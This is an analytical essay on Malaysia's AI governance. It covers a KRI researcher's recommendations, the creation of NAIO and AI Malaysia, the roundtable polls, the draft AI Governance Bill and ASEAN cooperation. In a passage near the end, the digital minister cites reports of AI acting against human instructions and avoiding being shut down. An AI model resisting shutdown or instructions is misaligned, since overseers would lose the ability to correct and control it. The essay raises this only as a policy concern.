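Tan has become more dismissive of catastrophic risk over time. In 2023 she reported the dispute between experts who warned of existential danger and those who called the warnings hype, and chose to study existing systems. By June 2024 she was calling concerns about a superintelligence that threatens humanity "hypothetical and overblown", and a possible distraction from problems AI had already caused. In her 2025 talk in Sarawak she again advised against being distracted by superintelligence or sentient machines. Gong and Khoo also wanted Malaysia to improve readiness "without speculating" about superintelligence, and The Sun attributes a similar view to KRI.

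Part of Tan's argument appears under the heading "AI is not sentient". She is right that people who think of a chatbot as human may trust it too much. But a system without feelings could still do enormous damage if it planned well, had access to important infrastructure and pursued the wrong goal, so doubts about machine sentience do little to rebut the warnings.

Her point about distraction is stronger. Malaysia has few specialists and mostly deploys AI that others build, so its officials can do more about scams than about foreign companies' most advanced models. She does not reject AI safety in general. In *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia*, Yeoh and Tan argue for regional cooperation against risks that cross borders, at a time when governments were turning from safety towards faster development.

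Still, AI has become much more capable since June 2024, so calling a risk "hypothetical" is now a weaker reason to set it aside. Tan prefers to record incidents and make policy from the data, which suits common, recoverable harms but doesn't work for a disaster that has to be prevented the first time. The two concerns also compete less than she suggests, because staff who can test a model for bias or security flaws could learn to test it for more dangerous abilities.

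### Six recommendations

The 2025 report recommends that Malaysia:

1. coordinate its existing AI initiatives and the people and bodies behind them;
2. take part in international cooperation and rule-making;
3. build an agile regulatory framework that uses other tools alongside legislation;
4. strengthen data governance;
5. improve understanding of AI's effects among experts and the public;
6. support research and independent oversight.

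The paper calls coordination the "backbone" of the other five. It warns that coordination needs sustained investment before it brings results, and that the whole programme may fail without adequate funding.

On data, they want both stronger safeguards and common principles for sharing, so that developers can build better technology for local conditions. These aims can conflict. A shared list of suspicious phone numbers and bank accounts might have saved Mrs Lim's money, but an agency could use the same channel to profile innocent people. Tan is aware of this, and in Sarawak she listed the urgency of sharing data alongside corporate and state surveillance "more powerful than ever". Common principles would therefore have to specify who may see which data, for what purpose and for how long. Gong and Khoo add that data rules have limited effect when people know little about their privacy rights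 and a few platforms set the terms.

The report treats consumer and civic education as the next step after AI literacy. Tan explained in Sarawak that people should learn how to use AI, and also how it affects their rights as consumers and their democratic institutions. The report also proposes connecting experts across disciplines and places, and including non-experts in discussions of AI governance. Including non-experts would partly address a limitation of the report's own evidence, which came from stakeholders and specialists.

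Tan considers oversight the "most lacking" area. In 2025 she said that Malaysia had no system for reporting AI-related harms and no repository of them. Such a repository would typically record what happened, which system was involved, who was using it and who was hurt. With enough cases, officials could decide which harms to address first, for example voice-cloning scams or faulty hiring software. The 2025 report also recommends collecting data on high-risk uses of AI by government and large companies, and tracking adoption by smaller firms.

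A repository, however, counts reports rather than harms, so a well-publicised problem can look more common than a hidden one. Companies also have little reason to volunteer their mistakes, which is why Tan and Nik Sharifulden (2025), in *Finding the Right Balance*, expect oversight to depend on legal requirements for transparency or other mandatory reporting. Even with such requirements, a repository would probably miss much of the societal harm Tan described in 2023, which individuals rarely report. Surveys of public trust would have to capture what it missed.

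### From a proposed agency to AI Malaysia

KRI publicly proposed a central AI agency on 2 September 2024, six days after the roundtable. The agency would be the "single focal point" for coordinating and implementing national strategy, connect experts in different sectors, and inform the public about AI's effects. The Cabinet had approved NAIO by the time Tan wrote her November article, and she suggested that NAIO take on some of these functions.

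ABI Research's *Malaysia's First AI Office Established to Regulate Policy and Guide Innovation* lists the seven deliverables NAIO began with. They included an action plan for 2026 to 2030, a regulatory framework for adopting AI, a code of ethics and a national report on AI trends. Another was an AI impact study for the government, whereas KRI had wanted the agency to inform the public.

In 2026 the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched AI Malaysia, a permanent corporation under the Ministry of Digital that builds on NAIO's functions. GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* reports that he unveiled the National AI Action Plan 2026–2030 and the Malaysia AI Safety Institute at the same event. The institute is meant to give regulators and organisations technical expertise on AI risks. That could ease the shortage of specialists, since a health or finance regulator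 could ask for help with testing instead of building its own laboratory. But in late November the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the government was still developing the institute, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

The Action Plan has five pillars: talent, policy, digital and data infrastructure, digital trust, and investment. Gobind presented it as a "whole-of-nation" approach that brings together government, industry, academia and civil society. The OECD's catalogue *AI initiatives from Malaysia* describes it as moving the country "from building readiness to delivering results". That description seems premature, given how many weaknesses Tan and her co-authors found in January 2025. According to TechNode Global, the government's own economic outlook report also described companies'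 readiness to make full use of AI as limited, and called for more attention to talent, data management and governance.

| What Tan or KRI asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A single body to coordinate national strategy | Exists: AI Malaysia, after NAIO |
| A strategy to follow the Roadmap | Exists: the Action Plan for 2026 to 2030 |
| Links between experts in different sectors | Partly: AI Malaysia provides a platform for cooperation |
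| Consumer and civic education | Partly: the AI literacy programme continues, with free AI tools as a reward for young people |
| A system for reporting AI incidents | Planned under the AI Governance Bill |
| Independent oversight of AI use | Missing: the safety institute is part of AI Malaysia |

The incident reporting plan is close to what Tan wanted. Gobind said it would let the government analyse patterns of risk and improve safeguards, and mentioned children's emotional dependence on chatbots as one concern. The Health Ministry and the Women, Family and Community Development Ministry would help run the response, which would be a good test of whether agencies can cooperate.

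The bigger gap is independence, because the safety institute belongs to a state corporation whose purpose is to advance AI. Its staff may have to report problems with projects their own organisation supports. The proposed law might not solve this. Access Partnership's *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* describes a Central AI Authority that would handle safety and enforcement as well as "AI enablement", which includes capacity building and the supervision of test schemes. A single body could share its few experts between these tasks, but it would also have to regulate the technology it was helping to spread. In November 2025, Sinar Project's *Leading Regional AI Governance* called for an independent AI safety oversight body and a registry of AI systems.

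The government set up a central agency three months after KRI proposed one, but the ministry had almost certainly started planning it before KRI went public. Tan's article cites a New Straits Times report of 12 September 2024, ten days after KRI's statement, which said the digital minister was due to reveal details of the office the following week. MOSTI had also proposed a central unit in 2021, and a government that complained of silos could have reached the same answer without outside help. KRI may have influenced the officials who attended its roundtable, or it may have learned from them what the government was already considering. A Cabinet paper that cited KRI's work, or an official who recalled changing the plan because of it, would be much better evidence of KRI's influence than the dates.

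## Voluntary standards now, law later

When the 2025 report came out, Malaysia's AI-specific rules were voluntary. In their article on the report, Tan and Nik Sharifulden recommend "a softer approach at the current time" and add that Malaysia "may have to transition to tighter rules and laws" in the longer term. From the start, they want a mix of hard laws and softer standards that sets out who is responsible for what and guards against high-risk uses. The mix would change as the country develops and adopts more AI.

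Tan sees a trade-off between slow adoption and unsafe AI, and wants the balance between guidance and enforcement to match the country's AI readiness. For instance, a legal duty to audit high-risk systems achieves little if the regulator has no one who can assess the audits.

### The polls at the 2024 roundtable

The case rests partly on what stakeholders wanted. At the 2024 roundtable, KRI held two online polls. The first asked whether AI governance should focus on building standards or on establishing laws, and 25 of 31 respondents (81%) chose standards. The second asked them to choose between horizontal regulation, with general rules for every field as in the European Union's AI Act, and sectoral regulation, with separate rules for fields such as finance and health. Sectoral regulation received 23 of 30 votes. Tan cautioned that the sample was not representative and the choices were "not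 binary", and called the result a "quick temperature check".

Her caution is justified. The first question was about the primary vehicle for governance, so participants who chose standards could also have supported a law, and neither poll covered how long the preference should last. The participants included companies that would have to comply with a law and officials who might have to enforce it. People whom a faulty loan or hiring system might reject were represented, at best, by civil society groups. The polls are better evidence of which policy would meet the least resistance in 2024 than of which would work best.

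### Six legal considerations

Tan and her co-author set out six points for Malaysia's legal framework.

1. Experts can start from existing laws and fill the gaps. Most stakeholders preferred to do this by sector, because sectors use AI differently, face different risks and are not equally prepared.
2. If Malaysia passes a horizontal law, it could be modular, with a basic framework law that people read together with sectoral rules and standards.
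3. Judges will also shape AI regulation through the precedents they set.
4. The law should be coherent across sectors, between Malaysia and other countries, and across the layers of AI technology, from infrastructure and data to models and applications.
5. Oversight will probably depend on legal requirements for algorithmic transparency or other mandatory reporting.
6. The law should fit with other tools, such as incident repositories and ISO standards, the technical standards of the International Organization for Standardization.

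The central bank has already taken the sectoral route, issuing a discussion paper that sought views on how its current framework may need to change as banks and insurers adopt AI, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. Relying on the courts is less promising for the harms that most interest Tan, because a court can rule only when somebody sues.

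The modular design is the most developed of these ideas, and the two authors credit it to stakeholders. Parliament would pass the framework once, and regulators could then update the components as the technology or its effects changed, without a lengthy process to amend the Act.

Suppose the Act requires hospitals and companies to test high-risk AI before using it, and leaves the details to each sector's regulator. The health regulator issues a standard requiring hospitals to check how often X-ray-reading software makes errors on Malaysian patients. Two years later, hospitals start buying systems that also order follow-up scans, so the regulator adds a rule that a doctor must approve each order. Parliament doesn't need to vote on the change, and the rules for banks stay the same.

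A drawback of this flexibility is that officials would write many of the most important rules, and members of parliament might never debate them. The framework would also do little until somebody wrote the modules, and writing them would require the scarce specialists whom Tan and her colleagues found missing from government.

The two authors add that law can enable AI as well as constrain it. Updated intellectual property law could clarify which uses are lawful for developers, and a robust framework could build public trust and help Malaysian companies sell to countries with stricter rules. Medical Protection, which supports healthcare professionals in legal disputes, similarly warns in its statement *Proposed AI Governance Bill a vital step, but more clarity needed* that unclear liability could hinder doctors' adoption of AI. This weakens the case for waiting, because a country can also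 fall behind if it lacks a law.

### Can mandatory transparency wait?

Tan's work on societal harm is hard to reconcile with voluntary standards. She wants public bodies to look for damage that no individual will report, and she accepts that such oversight probably needs mandatory transparency. If the council in the flood barrier example suspected that a social media feed was dividing its residents, it could ask the company how the feed ranked posts, but under voluntary standards the company could refuse to answer.

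Calling the soft approach temporary doesn't resolve this, because it is unclear when that approach would end. Tan and her co-author link tighter law to readiness, but they give no date, threshold or type of harm that would trigger it. The evidence for a change would also have to come from oversight, which voluntary rules leave weak. A government that receives few incident reports might conclude that voluntary rules are working when companies are just not reporting incidents.

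The recommended mix does include some hard law from the start. A duty to report incidents could come early, while more expensive duties, such as independent testing, could wait until Malaysia had enough people to carry them out. Sector regulators can also put pressure on companies without a new Act, since a bank is unlikely to ignore guidance from the central bank that supervises it. But a general-purpose chatbot that gives medical, financial and political advice does not belong to any one sector. The gradual approach makes sense for testing and certification, but much less for reporting and transparency, because later decisions depend on the information they produce.

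### Calls for binding duties and fears of their cost

Several Malaysian groups and experts have called for stronger measures. Sinar Project (2025), a civic technology group, argued that the national framework offered broad ethical principles but urgently needed "operational assurances", and called for mandatory risk assessments and enforcement across sectors. In The Star's *AI Bill to iron out usage* (2026), the cybersecurity expert Fong Choong Fook called for impact assessments for high-risk AI and independent audits. He favoured combining a central authority with sector regulators, which resembles the modular design but would bring binding duties sooner.

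In The Star's *Evolving AI could outpace regulation, warn experts* (2026), the lawyer Thulasy Suppiah said people should know when AI has influenced a decision about a job, a loan, healthcare or public services, receive an explanation and have access to human review. A voluntary standard could recommend these protections but would not give a rejected applicant the right to demand them.

Another commentator in the January article on the Bill warned against "stifling legitimate innovation". Baker McKenzie, whose Malaysian member firm is Wong & Partners, thinks the Bill would cover a very broad range of products and notes that smaller companies may lack the resources to deal with complex rules.

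The most detailed objections come from abroad, from BSA (2026), a global software trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. It wants a closed list of high-risk uses, at least 12 to 18 months to comply and no routine disclosure of source code. Its members would benefit from lighter duties, but some of its criticisms of the drafting are sound.

### The government pursues both

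Malaysia has worked on standards and legislation at the same time. KPMG (2026) reports that Gobind launched MY-AI Standards, a national platform for developing and applying AI standards, on 10 March 2026. CyberSecurity Malaysia built it with support from NAIO, the Department of Standards and the standards and testing body SIRIM, and has 12 months to show progress. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Regional Round-up* says the platform aims for clear, auditable standards that would also help combat AI-enabled scams. The platform is closer to Tan's soft approach than the Bill is. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reports that in October Gobind presented the platform, an AI ethics code and a safety initiative called MY-AISafe as technical support for the law.

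The government moved towards legislation sooner than "longer term" suggests. In June 2025, five months after the KRI report, it was still choosing between new laws and sector-specific standards (The Sun Daily, *Malaysia prepares legal framework for AI governance, says Gobind*, 2025). By October, Gobind was telling parliament that Malaysia would move beyond voluntary guidelines to a risk-based law (Abu Bakar, *Malaysia preparing risk-based AI law to address rising harms, minister says*, 2025). In November he said the Bill was in its final phase of drafting (The Star, *AI Governance Bill imminent*, 2025). This was probably too optimistic, since BSA described the public consultation eight months later as taking place at the "pre-drafting stage".

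### How the Bill compares with Tan's design

NAIO published its consultation paper on 10 July 2026 and accepted comments for three weeks. NAIO argues for a horizontal law, whereas the roundtable preferred sectoral regulation. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), NAIO acknowledges that relying on sector-specific frameworks risks fragmented and inconsistent standards. CyberPeace, an Indian non-profit, adds in *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* (2026) that NAIO thinks existing tools mostly respond after something has gone wrong.

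The fragmentation argument is strong for AI used in several sectors. If the health and insurance regulators defined "high risk" differently, a company that sold the same software to hospitals and insurers would need two sets of documents, and a product outside both fields might face no rules.

NAIO would keep sectoral regulation, however. A Central AI Authority would set the national baseline and could appoint existing regulators as "sectoral leads" to write guidelines and codes for their own fields. This is close to the modular law that Tan and her co-author described. Access Partnership warns that the sectoral leads could produce inconsistent obligations, so consistency would depend on whether the Authority can make them agree.

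| Element | Tan and her KRI colleagues | NAIO's proposal of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Sectoral rules first, perhaps a horizontal framework later | AI in all sectors, with exemptions for personal use and national defence or security |
| Central authority | A coordinating agency, with no firm position on regulatory powers | An authority that can investigate and enforce, and can delegate powers to sectoral leads |
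| Risk framework | Safeguards for high-risk uses, with enforcement suited to the country's readiness | A ban on systems meant to cause harm, structured duties for high-risk systems, lighter rules for the rest |
| Incident reporting | A repository, probably with mandatory reporting | Reports of incidents and near misses by companies, plus public complaints |
| Sandbox | Not among the six legal considerations, but consistent with an agile approach | Supervised testing, run centrally or by sectoral leads |

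The proposal covers developers, who shape what a system can do, and deployers, who use it. It would apply to any deployer established in Malaysia, even if the system runs on servers abroad. BSA objects that the "developer" category combines the company that trains a model, the one that adapts it and the one that builds it into a product. If a clinic uses a general chatbot to decide which patients to see first, BSA would hold the clinic responsible. Thulasy, by contrast, worries that responsibility could fall entirely on a local user when a foreign company made the important design decisions.

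Developers and deployers would need to have "due regard" for five principles: human dignity, transparency, accountability, safety and data governance. They would have to apply them actively, in proportion to the system's context and likely impact. This requirement goes further than the voluntary National Guidelines, but later regulations and codes would determine what it means in practice.

The risk framework fits Tan's ideas least well. NAIO's four baseline harms are death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of fundamental liberty and contravention of any written law. None of these occurs in the flood barrier example. Ainuddin Wahid Abdul Wahab, a professor at Universiti Malaya, made much the same objection in The Star, saying that biased hiring software and online misinformation can "quietly erode trust, fairness, and social cohesion" without injuring anyone.

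The fourth harm is too broad because, as BSA points out, a breach of the rules on buying office supplies could be treated as seriously as one that endangers people. It is also too narrow because it depends on existing law, which has gaps. Ainuddin notes that Malaysia's data protection law is unclear on whether an AI system may refuse someone a loan because of biased patterns in its data. If no other law forbids this, the refusal might not count as a harm. BSA proposes focusing on consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, credit and housing. This would deal with the loan case better but would still miss most societal harm.

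NAIO's list is not exhaustive, and the ministry already seems to be looking beyond it. Developers of chatbots for children would have to add content filters and regularly assess risks, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). Gobind worries about children becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, which is a harm to their relationships and much closer to what Tan had in mind in 2023.

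Another problem is that the ban applies to systems with "an intent to cause harm", so a system whose developer meant no harm would fall into the high-risk tier, however dangerous it was. That includes the kind of system Gobind described in October, when he said that the law was needed partly because AI may act against human instructions and avoid being shut down, as Anthropic had reported. His concern also shows that the government has not followed Tan's advice not to be distracted by more speculative risks, though the same law could cover both these and less speculative ones.

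The proposal's incident reporting duty does the most to meet Tan's demand for oversight. However, BSA notes that the duty appears to cover all AI systems, including low-risk ones, with no thresholds or deadlines. If a bank's AI leaked customer data, the bank might have to report the leak under data protection law, cybersecurity law, the central bank's rules and the new Act. Xinhua reported in November that the government would integrate the new mechanism with existing sectoral channels to avoid overlap. A single report that all the agencies could share would remove much of the duplication while still giving them the incident data.

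### Where the Bill stands

The government had not tabled the Bill by late November 2026, and the ministry was still drafting it at the end of October. In September, Gobind had said it would be tabled by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). If it passes in 2027 and companies get the transition period BSA wants, many duties may not apply until 2028 or later. Malaysia would then have had mostly soft rules for more than three years after the KRI report, so Tan's "for now" may last quite a while even though the government has chosen to legislate.

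Tan does not appear to have commented publicly on the Bill. The closest she comes is in *AI Governance*, an undated Morning Brief podcast about the challenges of building a governance framework, recorded when Malaysia aimed to establish AI standards "within the next year". That matches the timetable for MY-AI Standards, so the podcast probably dates from around March 2026, before the consultation. It is therefore unclear whether she thinks it is time for tighter law.

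### Taking part in international rules

Malaysia would struggle to enforce its law against a foreign developer with no staff or assets in the country. According to CyberPeace, the Malaysian law firm Edwin Lee & Partners raised this problem in its response to the consultation and called for a mechanism for international cooperation. Tan had argued more broadly in November 2024 that Malaysia should take an active part in global rule-making because AI crosses borders. The 2025 report also recommended this.

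She developed the regional side of the argument in a June 2025 article with Bryan Yeoh of the Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Yeoh and Tan argued that governments were losing interest in AI safety, citing Donald Trump's revocation of an executive order on AI risks and the European Union's decision to drop a proposed directive on AI liability. They feared that trade wars would make global cooperation harder, and looked to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) instead.

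Their main example is the scam farms of Myanmar and Cambodia, which have used AI to automate and expand online fraud. They put global losses at $18–37 billion in 2023, and report estimates that criminals trafficked more than 200,000 people and forced them to work in the farms. The figures show how serious cross-border scams are but don't isolate how much AI added to the losses.

Yeoh and Tan want ASEAN countries to work together on training specialists, monitoring incidents and sharing data. Common standards would make compliance cheaper, and a bloc of 700 million people could negotiate with large technology companies from a stronger position. As ASEAN's chair in 2025, Malaysia championed an ASEAN AI Safety Network to support research, compatible rules and a common voice in global discussions. Yeoh and Tan urged Malaysia to keep supporting the network afterwards and to help its neighbours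 put ASEAN's AI guides into practice.

A research and standards network could help potential scam victims, though it can't close scam farms, which takes police and governments willing to act. If banks in Singapore noticed a new voice-cloning trick, for example, a shared incident system could warn Malaysian banks before the criminals reached their customers. Malaysia would have little to contribute in return until it had its own reporting system, and incident reporting is one of the duties still awaiting the Bill.
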